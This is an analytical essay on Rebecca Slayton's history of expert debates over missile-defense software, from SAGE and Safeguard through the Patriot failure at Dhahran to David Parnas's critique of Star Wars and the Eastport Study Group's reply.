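# Rebecca Slayton's Arguments that Count: Computer Scientists' Authority in Missile Defense Debates

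## The book and its central idea

Rebecca Slayton's *Arguments that Count* (2013) is a history of how American physicists and computer scientists judged missile defense between 1949 and 2012. A missile defense is a system for detecting, tracking and destroying ballistic missiles or their warheads before they land. Slayton starts by asking why the country's senior science advisers spent decades assessing the radars and interceptor missiles but largely ignored the risks of the computing. Scientists had already recognised in the 1950s that only high-speed computers could keep pace with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the long-range rockets that carry nuclear warheads. Yet software reached the front page of the *New York Times* only in 1985, when the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a Pentagon panel advising on President Reagan's "Star Wars" program, the Strategic Defense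 Initiative (SDI).

The physicist Richard Garwin expressed the advisers' attitude bluntly when he said the systems would fail for physical reasons, so "why should I waste my time ..." Slayton quotes him on page 6, according to the review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a US Air Force journal. Garwin was a critic of SDI and, as a senior scientist at IBM, was familiar with computers. His reasoning is valid, since one sufficient reason for failure is enough to reject a system. But a critic who argues only from physics has no argument left if engineers solve the physical problems.

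### What a missile defense has to do

An ICBM reaches its target in about thirty minutes, and shorter-range missiles take less. In *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, a 2014 article for the Federation of American Scientists, Slayton divides the flight into three phases. The boost phase lasts three to five minutes, while the rocket climbs out of the atmosphere. Geography and physics make interception during this phase impractical for the foreseeable future. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space. The defender has the most time here, but the attacker can hide the warhead among decoys and chaff. In the terminal phase, the air slows the decoys and the warhead becomes easier to track, but the defender has only a few minutes left.

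Within that half hour, sensors must pick up the missile, and computers must turn successive radar returns into a track that predicts where the object will be next. The system must then tell warheads from decoys, assign an interceptor to each warhead and guide it there, while passing data between radars and weapons that may be on different continents. Battle-management software does this linking, sorting and assigning. Faster computers shorten the calculation, but they don't ensure that the program interprets the radar data correctly.

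Missile defense must also meet an unusually high standard. Slayton notes that in the Second World War air defenses could deter bombers by stopping 10 percent of them. A single nuclear warhead that gets through, however, can destroy a city. The software therefore has to work in the first few minutes of a real attack, and nobody can stage a realistic nuclear attack beforehand to find the errors.

### Disciplinary repertoires

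Slayton trained in physical chemistry and is now a historian of technology in Cornell University's Department of Science and Technology Studies and the Reppy Institute for Peace and Conflict Studies. Her later research is on the rise of cybersecurity expertise, and in 2020 she published an essay on artificial intelligence. *Arguments that Count* draws on interviews and newly found documents. Its chapters alternate between the weapons debates and the growth of software engineering as a profession, because her explanation depends on both.

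That explanation rests on what Slayton calls a disciplinary repertoire, the codified knowledge and mathematical rules a profession uses to frame a new problem. In *The problem of missile defence* (2014), a review for *Physics World*, the physicist Philip Webber points out that experts also use their repertoire to separate the part of a problem they can present as technical from the part that is openly political.

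If the government asked an adviser in the 1960s about a proposed radar, the adviser could use known equations to calculate, from the radar's power and antenna size, how far away it could detect a warhead. The adviser could do this before anyone built the radar, other physicists could check the calculation, and the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of the arms race. No comparable equation exists for predicting whether a program that nobody has written will contain a fatal error. A programmer could report that large programs usually arrive late and fail in use, but an official who wanted the system could dismiss this as pessimism.

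According to *Who Speaks For Science?*, an account in Science Codex of a talk by Slayton, officials could easily dismiss computer specialists as pessimists in the 1960s debate over anti-ballistic missiles, which ended in the argument about President Nixon's Safeguard system. The specialists lacked standing, meaning a profession's recognised right to be heard on a policy question as experts and not only as citizens. By the 1980s, according to the same account, they had mathematical models for analysing complex systems they had not worked on themselves, and more seats on Defense Department panels.

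Two of Slayton's articles make the role of the mathematics less clear. In *Disciplining Technopolitics* she writes that physicists analysed idealised versions of SDI, while computer experts analysed complex, faulty systems and persuaded people by appealing to common sense. In *Speaking as scientists* she adds that physicists found some consensus around natural laws, whereas the computing profession stayed divided between theory and practice. If common sense did much of the persuading, the new science of computing may have contributed less to the content of the warning than to the credentials of the people who gave it. Models and panel seats arrived over the same years, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone. The evidence is stronger for the negative half of the thesis, that the advisers studied what their tools could measure and left the rest out of their advice.

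### Arbitrary complexity

Slayton takes her account of why the physicists' methods worked poorly on software from *No Silver Bullet*, a 1987 essay by the software engineer Fred Brooks. Brooks observes that for three centuries the sciences advanced by building simplified models, deriving properties from them and checking these by experiment. This method works as long as the details left out of the model are inessential. For example, one can predict a warhead's path from its speed, gravity and air resistance without knowing how it is wired. A program's behavior depends on its details, so a description that omits them often omits the behavior one wants to understand.

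Brooks grants that physics also deals with terribly complicated objects, but physicists believe that unifying principles lie underneath. He cites Einstein's conviction that God is not capricious. Programmers have no such assurance, because much of what they must master is "arbitrary complexity" that human institutions impose "without rhyme or reason". A program has to fit other machines, file formats and office procedures, which differ because different people designed them at different times. Redesigning the program cannot remove this complexity, because it comes from outside the program.

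Slayton applies the idea to missile defense, where battle-management software has to connect interceptors, radars, satellites and consoles with the procedures of American, European, Japanese and South Korean commands. Export rules and mistrust between allies affect which systems can exchange data, and a new adversary or a change of government can alter the requirements again. Stephen Cimbala's review essay on the book (2014) quotes her judgment that today's defenses face fewer missiles but "greater informational complexity". They have a better chance of working as physical systems than their Cold War predecessors had, but they may be harder to build as information systems.

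Slayton draws a stronger conclusion from Brooks's argument than he did. Brooks predicted that no single technique would bring a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade, but he thought that steady, disciplined effort could bring such a gain. Slayton concludes that arbitrary complexity sets fundamental limits on reliable software, and that programs become trustworthy only through real use and the repair of the errors that turn up. She can point to a 2007 panel of software engineers who agreed that Brooks's essay had held up. But Ronald Miller, who reviewed the book for the American Physical Society after a career in missile intelligence, notes that Slayton's own evidence shows that computer professionals disagree about these limits. Some think perfectly reliable software will always be impossible, while others think good practice and continual testing can achieve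 it for at least some complex systems. Her thesis about advice requires only the weaker claim that nobody could calculate the reliability of such software in advance the way a physicist calculates the range of a radar.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire at the Scud. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programs for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's software in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

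The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict a missile's path, the program had to convert that count into seconds, which meant multiplying by 0.1. In binary notation 0.1 has an endless expansion, much as one third does in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The program therefore cut the number short. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), worked out from the GAO's figures that the stored value was too small by one part in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. The loss per tick was

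0.1 s ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.000000095 s.

A hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks, so by then the converted time lagged by about 0.34 seconds.

This mattered because of the range gate. Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, the system calculated where the object should appear next and processed only the echoes from that region. An error in time shifts the region by the size of the error multiplied by the missile's speed. The GAO calculated the effect for different running times:

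| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of operation, the Scud would lie outside the gate and the system could no longer track it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Its search region had moved 687 metres off the target. This is not the distance by which an interceptor missed, because the battery launched none. The figure implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere the GAO gives a rounder speed of 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres, still far beyond the point at which tracking failed.

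The same rounding had done little harm in the Patriot's intended use. Engineers designed the system to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about Mach 2. They expected crews to move it every few hours to avoid detection, and the restart after each move would set the clock back to zero. In the Gulf, the Army kept batteries in fixed positions for days and used them against missiles flying at about Mach 5.

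Skeel also found that a partial improvement to the software had made an old, nearly harmless flaw dangerous. Tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses, so if both times carry nearly the same error, subtraction almost cancels it. When programmers adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate conversion routine, but they did not insert it at every one of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The program then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the full error in the result.

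The Army had some warning on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems that long. They released a correction on 16 February and told users five days later that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have cleared the error. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

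The arithmetic is elementary, but an adviser could not have used the physics of radar to predict how long a crew would leave the battery switched on, or which lines of code a programmer would overlook. In that respect Dhahran is a good example of what Slayton means by arbitrary complexity. It is weaker evidence that software caused the soldiers' deaths, since they might have died even if the clock had worked. Slayton herself cites an analysis which found that the Patriot failed in at least 28 of 29 attempts to intercept Scuds during the war, in large part because the Scuds broke up on re-entry and corkscrewed, so Garwin's physical reasons for failure were also present.

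For nuclear defense, the more important detail is how long the fix took. The Army needed weeks of war, and Israeli recordings of the system in use, to find and correct the fault. Installing a new version of the software required shutting a Patriot down for at least an hour or two, and an exchange of ICBMs would be over in less time than that.

### Reception

The book won the 2015 Computer History Museum Prize of SIGCIS, a society of historians of computing. In its citation, the society praised Slayton for analyzing the institutional and rhetorical sides of the experts' arguments. Reviewers were mostly favorable, though some of their objections concern how much she has explained.

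Major Joseph Page, the Air Force space officer who reviewed the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, complained that it gives physics too little room for a book with "physics" in its subtitle. He suggested that Slayton had perhaps followed Garwin's advice, but this reverses Garwin's point, since Garwin was explaining why he ignored software. The complaint has little bearing on her thesis, because she asks why physics dominated the advice on missile defense, and she can answer that without settling whether an interceptor can hit a warhead. Readers who want to know whether missile defense is feasible will need other books.

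Webber, who chairs the British group Scientists for Global Responsibility, regretted that Slayton used only American sources. British computer professionals made the same case about software in the 1980s, through groups such as Electronics and Computing for Peace. The omission matters little for a history of advice to the American government, but it limits the general claim about disciplines and authority. Studying a second country with different advisory bodies would have shown whether the growth of computer science had the same effect elsewhere.

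Webber's other objection, that Slayton neglects funding and lobbying, is more serious. Money offers a rival explanation of why officials listened to some experts and dismissed others. Slayton does give interests some attention, and Miller credits her with carefully reporting the views of those who stood to profit from government contracts. Still, a theory of what experts could say with authority does not by itself explain what governments bought. Webber's objection therefore weakens any inference from the advice to the decisions, though it leaves her account of the advice mostly intact.

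Miller wrote that the claim that nobody can test a missile defense realistically may once have been true, but he was not sure it still held for the variety of systems the United States now has. Slayton's 2014 article supplies a partial answer from the 2003 Iraq war. By the Army's count, a newer Patriot stopped all nine missiles that threatened the sites it was defending. Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet in the same campaign, killing three airmen. Slayton accepts that the newer system had proved itself against that set of targets but denies that the result carries over to a different set.

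## Software warnings without standing, 1949–1984

Programmers ran into most of the difficulties of missile defense software during the 1950s, while building a defense against Soviet bombers. The US Air Force's SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) network had one to two dozen computer centers. Each center received digitized radar data from several sites, tracked aircraft automatically and guided interceptors to them by radio. IBM built each center's vacuum-tube computer in duplicate so that one machine could take over from the other, and the pair covered about the area of a football field. Les Earnest, who worked on the system as an engineer from 1956 to 1960, gave this account from memory in *SAGE-BOMARC risks* (1989).

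SAGE also came to control BOMARC, a ground-to-air missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. Earnest's colleagues found that if a crew tested the launch circuits and then turned the switch back to "operate" without resetting each missile, every missile they had tested would launch. They also found that if both telephone lines carrying launch commands failed, the receiver would amplify the noise and read it as random digits. They calculated that the noise would produce a "fire" command after a little over two minutes on average, though it was extremely unlikely to produce the further commands needed for a launch. A couple of weeks after Earnest reported this, both lines to a site in Maryland failed, and a missile rose into position, began its launch sequence and aborted. The calculation was as rigorous as a radar equation, but the engineers could make it only because somebody had already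 noticed the fault.

J.C.R. Licklider, an MIT professor who had directed Pentagon funding of computer research in the early 1960s, later drew lessons about programming from SAGE. A prototype on Cape Cod worked in less than a year, so planners expected SAGE to be a larger copy of it. They underestimated the programming by 6,000 man-years at a time when the world had about 1,000 programmers. The work seemed to be on schedule until a few weeks before the first full software test, then slipped by a year, and then by another. Each center also turned out to need custom programs.

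SAGE never faced a realistic test. Earnest thought it would have worked only in peacetime, because Soviet bombers would have jammed the radars and left the tracking programs without usable data.

Little of this experience reached the scientists who advised presidents on missile defense. The Air Force and its contractors had gained it, but the Army ran missile defense from the late 1950s. The BOMARC faults stayed out of public view for thirty years. The Air Force also resisted bad news internally. When Earnest's group reported that a proposed interceptor could work well without SAGE, the Air Force commissioned a rebuttal and insisted that anyone who asked for the report receive both. Licklider wrote that individuals had learned more from such projects than organizations had, and that no convenient source collected the lessons. Slayton's idea of a disciplinary repertoire helps explain why stories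 of late programs were less persuasive than equations. But secrecy and the division between the services would have kept much of the experience from the physicists anyway.

### How the physicists saw missile defense

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave a group of outside scientists direct access to the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Many of them had made their reputations developing radar and nuclear weapons in the Second World War. When the Army asked to deploy its first missile defense, Nike Zeus, the advisers recommended against it, and both Eisenhower and Kennedy refused.

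The next design, Nike-X, addressed some of their objections. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) describes two main changes. Nike-X had radars that steered their beams electronically, so they could track many more objects than a turning antenna could. It also had two layers of nuclear-armed interceptors. The long-range Spartan would attack warheads in space, and the fast, short-range Sprint would wait until the atmosphere had slowed the lighter decoys and exposed the warheads among them. The attacker could respond with more warheads, better decoys, or a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to blind the radar. Advisers could estimate the effect of each move from physics and the number of weapons on each side. In these estimates, they considered mainly the computer's speed and capacity, and did not account for the chance that its program was wrong.

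The physicists' standing got them a hearing but did not guarantee that they would prevail. In 1967 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara brought the past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors to see President Johnson. All except John Foster, the serving research director, argued against deployment. Johnson went ahead with Sentinel, a thin anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defense against China, partly because he feared that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap."

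### Safeguard and the Senate

Many people living near the planned Sentinel sites did not want nuclear-armed interceptors there. On 14 March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used nearly the same equipment but moved the sites away from the cities. The full plan had up to twelve sites. The first two, in Montana and North Dakota, would protect silos holding American Minuteman ICBMs. Later sites would give the population some protection against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

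That spring, outside scientists testified before Congress against a missile defense. Congress had previously relied on the Defense Department's experts. The scientists' main technical objection was that each site depended on one large, vulnerable radar. If the Soviet Union destroyed it, the interceptors there would be useless. In March, a White House aide had estimated that the Senate would reject even a modified system by 58 votes to 42. On 6 August the Senate split 50–50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew's tie-breaking vote saved the program.

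### The case against the software

By that summer about 150 computer specialists had formed Computer Professionals Against ABM. Their chairman was Daniel McCracken, who had written ten books on programming. The executive committee included Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, and Paul Armer, who directed Stanford's computation center and was president of the American Federation of Information Processing Societies. These were prominent people in computing, so Slayton's claim that the specialists lacked standing cannot mean that they lacked credentials in their own field.

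They asked the public to imagine a new computer system taking over the whole country's air traffic control at once, with no old system running alongside it and no trial under real conditions. They argued that Safeguard would be even harder because its task was more complex and nobody could define it precisely. Engineers could not test the system realistically or improve it gradually in service. They concluded that it probably could not be made to work, and warned that a false radar reading or a programming error might fire nuclear interceptors when no attack was under way. They said Congress should reject the project "on technical grounds alone".

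Licklider made the argument more carefully in "Underestimates and Overexpectations", his chapter in a 1969 book against Safeguard edited by the lawyer Abram Chayes and the former presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner. He held that every complex program contains errors, even when its programmers are good, because nobody can run it through all its possible states. He thought engineers could still "master" such a program without perfecting it, but only if they developed it in stages, tested the whole system extensively and operated it more or less continually in a setting where mistakes were tolerable.

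Licklider's example was the telephone company's electronic switching system. Engineers spent about three years developing it, six months running it in a pilot installation and a year in a second one, correcting hundreds of flaws. Licklider also considered the nearest things to counterexamples, the Polaris missile submarines and the manned space program. He replied that their tasks stayed the same over time and their crews could practice them, while a missile defense would face a changing threat and a complete test would mean exploding nuclear warheads.

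Adding programmers to a large project lowers each one's output, and he suggested that no organization could produce complex, integrated software faster than 10,000 to 20,000 instructions a month. For illustration, he supposed a missile defense with ten million instructions, which would take between 42 and 83 years to write at those rates.

### How officials responded

According to Rahul Kanakia of the Stanford News Service, Slayton said in a talk that officials easily dismissed the computer specialists as pessimists. One of Nixon's remarks fits this claim. When the former astronaut John Glenn objected that nobody knew whether the system would work, Nixon asked whether Glenn had known that the first space shot "would absolutely work". This was a poor answer to Licklider, who had explained why space missions were different, but Nixon was replying to Glenn's general doubt, not to the argument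 about software.

The administration also looked for favorable experts. A memo from Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, included a "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM", which named additional scientists who probably supported the system. In 1970 Foster told senators that an expert committee had found the equipment would do the job the Defense Department wanted. Two of the committee's members, the physicists Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, denied having endorsed it.

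The computer specialists' warning did persuade some people in the government. In the CIA's *Comments on ABM* (1969), an internal memo on the Chayes and Wiesner book, an analyst wrote that the book had "properly emphasized" the difficulty of the software, and that its main problem areas matched those the missile defense contractors had reported to the agency. The six pages the memo cites on software range from page 15 to page 129, so the book, co-edited by one of the leading presidential advisers, discussed the subject in more than one chapter. The analyst accepted that the software was difficult but did not go as far as saying that it could not work.

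The papers from the Nixon archives that Spinardi uses suggest that officials mostly ignored the software argument and seldom tried to refute it. Their serious private doubts about Safeguard concerned the exposed radars, Chinese and Soviet decoys, and the number of Soviet warheads. One Army analysis projected that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles in an all-out attack. Advisers with such figures did not need an argument about software to doubt the system. This supports Slayton's view that the advice followed what physicists could calculate, but "dismissed as pessimism" describes only part of what happened.

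### What Bell Laboratories built

Bell Laboratories led Safeguard's development. In *Management and Overall Approach*, part of its project history, its managers later wrote that they had completed development on schedule and met the specifications. They called this important because opponents had argued that it could not be done. They also admitted to "major problems" with the long-range radar's software, blamed these on the lack of a prototype, and wrote that the software effort would have failed without strict control of changes.

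This record counts against the boldest claim of Computer Professionals Against ABM. It also weakens the group's claim that gradual development was impossible, since Bell's engineers had tested a prototype of the shorter-range radar and its interceptors on a Pacific atoll and added functions in steps. According to *SAFEGUARD System*, another chapter of the history, the programmers wrote nearly 2.5 million instructions in six years, or about 35,000 a month, well above Licklider's suggested ceiling. But only 735,000 of them belonged to the real-time programs that ran the defense and its exercises, or about 10,000 a month, at the bottom of his range. His estimate of the pace therefore holds up if it applies only to the hardest part of the work. The project was feasible because Safeguard needed far fewer instructions than the ten million he had imagined.

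To test the programs, the engineers divided each site's computer into two parts. One part generated the radar echoes of an imaginary attack, while the other ran the real defense programs and responded as it would in battle. The engineers could run the system at its full design load, but they acknowledged that they could not exhaustively test every form of attack. Licklider's point about testing was that such an exercise can show that a program handles the attack its designers imagined, but not that they imagined the right one.

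In April 1970 Kissinger told Nixon that "the Bell people" expected the system to meet its specifications but to contribute very little militarily. The reason was again the system's design, above all its reliance on a few large radars, and not its software.

The 1972 ABM Treaty and a 1974 protocol left the United States with one site, in North Dakota. The Army declared it fully operational at the end of September 1975. Within days the House of Representatives voted to deactivate it, and the Army withdrew it from service in February 1976. The program had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars. Its software was never used against an attack, so neither Bell nor its critics learned whether it would have worked.

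### A dispute over professional argument

The argument over expert testimony continued after the Senate vote. In November 1969 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had testified for Safeguard, asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine the professional conduct of his opponents. Operations research applies mathematics to military and business decisions. In September 1971 the society's committee published guidelines for the profession and a long critique of the 1969 testimony. The committee faulted Wiesner, the physicist Steven Weinberg, the writer Ralph Lapp and the former Pentagon official George Rathjens, and largely sided with Wohlstetter.

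Much of the critique concerned how many undefended Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack in the mid-1970s. Rathjens had estimated at least 25 percent, and Wohlstetter 5 percent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) gathered objections to the critique. The Federation opposed Safeguard, but some of the objections came from people with authority in the field. Philip Morse, ORSA's first president, threatened to leave the society. Richard Garwin, who had taken no public part in the debate, said the committee had applied "sophisticated operations research techniques" to shaky assumptions. Five of ORSA's thirteen officers and council members opposed publishing the critique, partly because the committee had judged people who had refused to take part.

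The society's journal printed letters from both sides in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). Douglas Brooks, an operations analyst, complained that the committee had checked the calculations but lost sight of their purpose, deciding how much protection Safeguard should provide. Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, replied that the inquiry had needed some limit. He also defended criticizing outsiders, arguing that astronomers could reject Immanuel Velikovsky's theories of the solar system whether or not he called himself an astronomer.

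Edie was right that a profession may criticize outsiders who use its methods. But Rathjens and Wohlstetter disagreed mainly about what Soviet missiles would be able to do six years later, and a committee cannot settle that by checking arithmetic. The inquiry favored arguments that colleagues could recalculate. Licklider's case rested on experience with earlier systems, and he doubted that anyone could compile authoritative figures on their delays and failures, so he would have had little to show by the committee's standard. The White House welcomed the report. Donald Rumsfeld, then a counselor to Nixon, wrote that experts who testified in future would be "considerably more careful".

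### From the software crisis to the Pentagon's panels

Computer specialists were already describing their troubles as a general problem. In October 1968, five months before Nixon announced Safeguard, about fifty of them met at Garmisch in West Germany, under NATO's sponsorship, to discuss a "software crisis" of late, costly and unreliable programs. The organizers had chosen the name "software engineering" as a provocation, because programming still lacked the theory and settled practice of other branches of engineering. Slayton calls her chapter on the Safeguard debate "What Crisis?", and the timing shows that specialists' alarm about their own work was not enough to impress outsiders. It may even have hurt the critics' case, since an official could conclude from the crisis that programmers needed better management.

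During the 1970s software engineering became an academic field, with its own conferences and, from 1975, a journal published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Some researchers studied how to divide a large program into parts that programmers could change separately. Others developed formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification, though such a proof does not show whether the specification correctly describes the attack a system would face. A computer scientist could now analyze a system without having helped build it.

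The Defense Department had paid for computer research since the early 1960s, so its money alone does not explain the change either. Spending aimed at software itself was new. The department sponsored a common programming language, Ada, which became a standard in 1983, and in 1984 it chose Carnegie Mellon University to run a Software Engineering Institute. This support strengthened the field but also gave some of its members a financial interest in the department's programs.

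Computer scientists also gained seats on the department's expert panels, where they could question a program before officials had committed to it. After President Reagan called for a new missile defense in March 1983, the Pentagon commissioned a study under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA. One of its panels dealt specifically with battle management, communications and data processing.

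## David Parnas and the Star Wars software dispute

In October 1983 the Fletcher study's panel on battle management concluded that missile defense software would be far more complex than any civil or military software yet produced. The SDI Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran the program, later convened its own panel on computing. In May 1985 it asked David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, to serve on the panel for $1,000 a day, as Parnas recounts in *SDI* (1988). He attended the first meeting, spent two weeks writing papers on the problems, and resigned on 28 June. Mohr's *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) reported the resignation in the *New York Times* on 12 July. Parnas repeated his case to a Senate subcommittee on 3 December, and Gordon's *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (1985) covered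 the hearing.

Officials could not easily treat Parnas as an opponent of weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported that he held a security clearance and had advised the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972, and called him the first scientist hired by SDIO known to have quit. With his resignation he submitted eight essays, which were published that autumn as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). In them he wrote that he had not previously objected to defense work.

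He also knew from experience how hard military software was to improve. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to build a second version of one of the Navy's real-time programs, to show that the methods academics recommended would work in practice. They expected the job to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. Parnas had also helped develop the software of the A-7 attack aircraft. That program had at most 32,000 instructions, yet adapting it to one new missile cost about $8 million, according to *SDI* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which gave Congress technical advice. Estimates for SDI's software started at around ten million instructions.

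### States and continuity

Parnas began with the mathematics that other engineers rely on. Continuous functions describe how a beam bends or an amplifier responds, so a small change in the input changes the output only slightly. An engineer who knows how far a beam bends under ten tons and under twenty can estimate how far it bends under fifteen. This kind of estimate is unreliable for a program, because changing the input by one unit can make the program follow a different branch of its instructions.

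Nor can testers check a program's states one by one. A hundred variables that each hold a yes or a no can combine in

2<sup>100</sup> ≈ 1.27 × 10<sup>30</sup>

ways. A machine that checked a billion combinations every second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them. Even a pocket calculator is beyond exhaustive testing. OTA cites the computer scientist John Shore, who worked out that trying every addition on an eight-digit calculator, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

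Calculators have many states and people still trust them, so a large number of states does not by itself make a device unreliable. Parnas argued that computer circuits consist of many copies of small parts, and engineers can test each kind of part completely. Software has little such repetition. Programmers can divide it into modules and analyze each one, but the modules interact in more ways than a person can keep in mind. Parnas called this a fundamental difference between hardware and software that better technology would not remove.

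John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", rejected that conclusion. In his draft notes *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. He was right about this. Parnas's argument from the number of states rules out complete testing, but a proof can cover all the states at once, much as algebra establishes a fact about every number without trying each one.

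### Proof without a specification

In a separate argument about proof, Parnas said that the programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long and performed neatly defined mathematical tasks. He knew of only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and he thought its assumptions extremely unrealistic.

Parnas's main objection was that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for SDI, whatever the size of the program. Any proof that the software was correct would need a specification to check it against. The software would have to recognize warheads and decoys whose characteristics the Soviet Union could change on the day of the attack. If the specification described the wrong decoys, the program would fail even with a flawless proof that it met the specification.

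McCarthy's own proposal has this problem. He wanted programmers to build a simulated environment and prove that the defense worked in it, but such a proof would show only that the defense could beat the simulated attack. He recognized that the models of enemy weapons would be uncertain and said the programs would have to adapt. He also argued that critics could not know that SDI's software would fail, since nobody yet knew which sensors and weapons the system would use. That was a fair reason to continue research but a weaker reason to trust a finished system, because the attacker could still change its missiles after the defender had settled on a design.

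Parnas's estimate of how far proof could go is now outdated. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its mathematical library, certified a 17-million-line proof of that hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A machine can now check arguments vastly longer than any Parnas had seen, although a proof of that length is not the same as a verified program of that length. Battle-management software also lacks an exact statement like the one the Riemann hypothesis has had since 1859, because part of what the software must do depends on an adversary's secret choices.

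Parnas was also doubtful about automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program from a description of the task. He considered the phrase a euphemism for using a higher-level language than programmers already had, and did not expect anything substantially different to become practical for real-time systems. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, though about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. His general doubt is out of date, but his specific reason for thinking that automatic programming would not rescue SDI still holds, because a program generated from a description cannot contain facts about enemy decoys that nobody knew when writing the description.

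Parnas made a related point about expert systems, the AI programs of the time that applied rules collected from human specialists. He asked whether anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. If nobody could, programmers had no specialist whose rules they could use.

### No rehearsal and no repairs

Much of Parnas's case rested on his observation that programs become reliable by being corrected in use. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to fix software, and soldiers in Vietnam had trucks with notes on the walls about debugging the computers inside. A war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such corrections to SDI's software, and nobody could test it beforehand under realistic conditions. J.C.R. Licklider had made much the same argument about Safeguard in 1969.

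Commander James Offutt, SDIO's deputy director for battle management, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable enough, but he was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Simulation addresses the problem of practice, since designers can run a program against thousands of imaginary attacks. As with Safeguard's simulated attacks, its value depends on how well the designers have guessed what a real attack would look like.

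McCarthy offered AT&T's electronic switching software as a counterexample. He wrote that it had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. Other accounts weaken this example. The switching system that Licklider described had taken a long time to correct in its first installations, and OTA found that the long-distance telephone network became highly dependable only after extensive use and modification.

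At the Senate hearing, Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at Bell Laboratories, made a better argument, using the telephone network as an example. He said the network was more reliable than its individual components, so a large defense could also work despite errors. According to Gordon, Parnas replied that the network had been in use for a long time and did not face an enemy trying to make it fail.

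Parnas wrote in his essays that he had seen software tolerate failures only under certain conditions: engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, component failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. A telephone company can meet most of these conditions. A Soviet attack would destroy several components at once, in ways the defender might not have foreseen, when the computers had the most work and the least time to do it.

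### The Eastport Study Group

Charles Seitz, a computer scientist at Caltech, stayed on the panel. He told the Los Angeles Times in July that he was not convinced that the system was feasible or that it was infeasible. He objected to how quickly Parnas had reached his judgment but did not dispute his premises. By December the panel, now called the Eastport Study Group, had a more definite answer. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985), which Seitz did much to put together, concluded that technology available within several years could produce the software, provided SDIO chose a suitable architecture for the whole defense.

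The group thought the designs it had seen were unlikely to succeed because they required excessively sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately, and Parnas would probably have agreed. Contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and expected battle management to account for less than 5 percent of the cost.

The group instead proposed dividing the satellites into battle groups that could track targets and fire with little direction from above. It found that tight coordination (to stop two platforms from shooting at the same missile, for example) improved performance by only about 20 percent in some cases. Giving up that improvement would simplify the software and let testers infer the performance of the whole defense from tests of small parts. The group compared this to testing offensive missiles. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can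 expect about 80 percent of a large force to do so, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

This was the most substantial reply Parnas received. It answers his point about the unprecedented size of the program and partly answers his point about testing. The group accepted much of the rest. It agreed that the software would contain errors and that only a war could test it at full scale, and it did not expect program verification, artificial intelligence or automatic programming to be sufficient.

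The comparison with missiles depends on failures being independent, which is harder to assume for software. OTA pointed out that a copy of a faulty program fails under the same conditions as the original. If every battle group ran the same software, a decoy that fooled one group could fool them all, and repeated tests with other kinds of decoy would not reveal the problem. OTA also noted that reducing coordination between components tends to make them more complicated, since each may have to track more objects and identify decoys itself. Parnas told the Senate that his criticisms also applied to decentralized designs.

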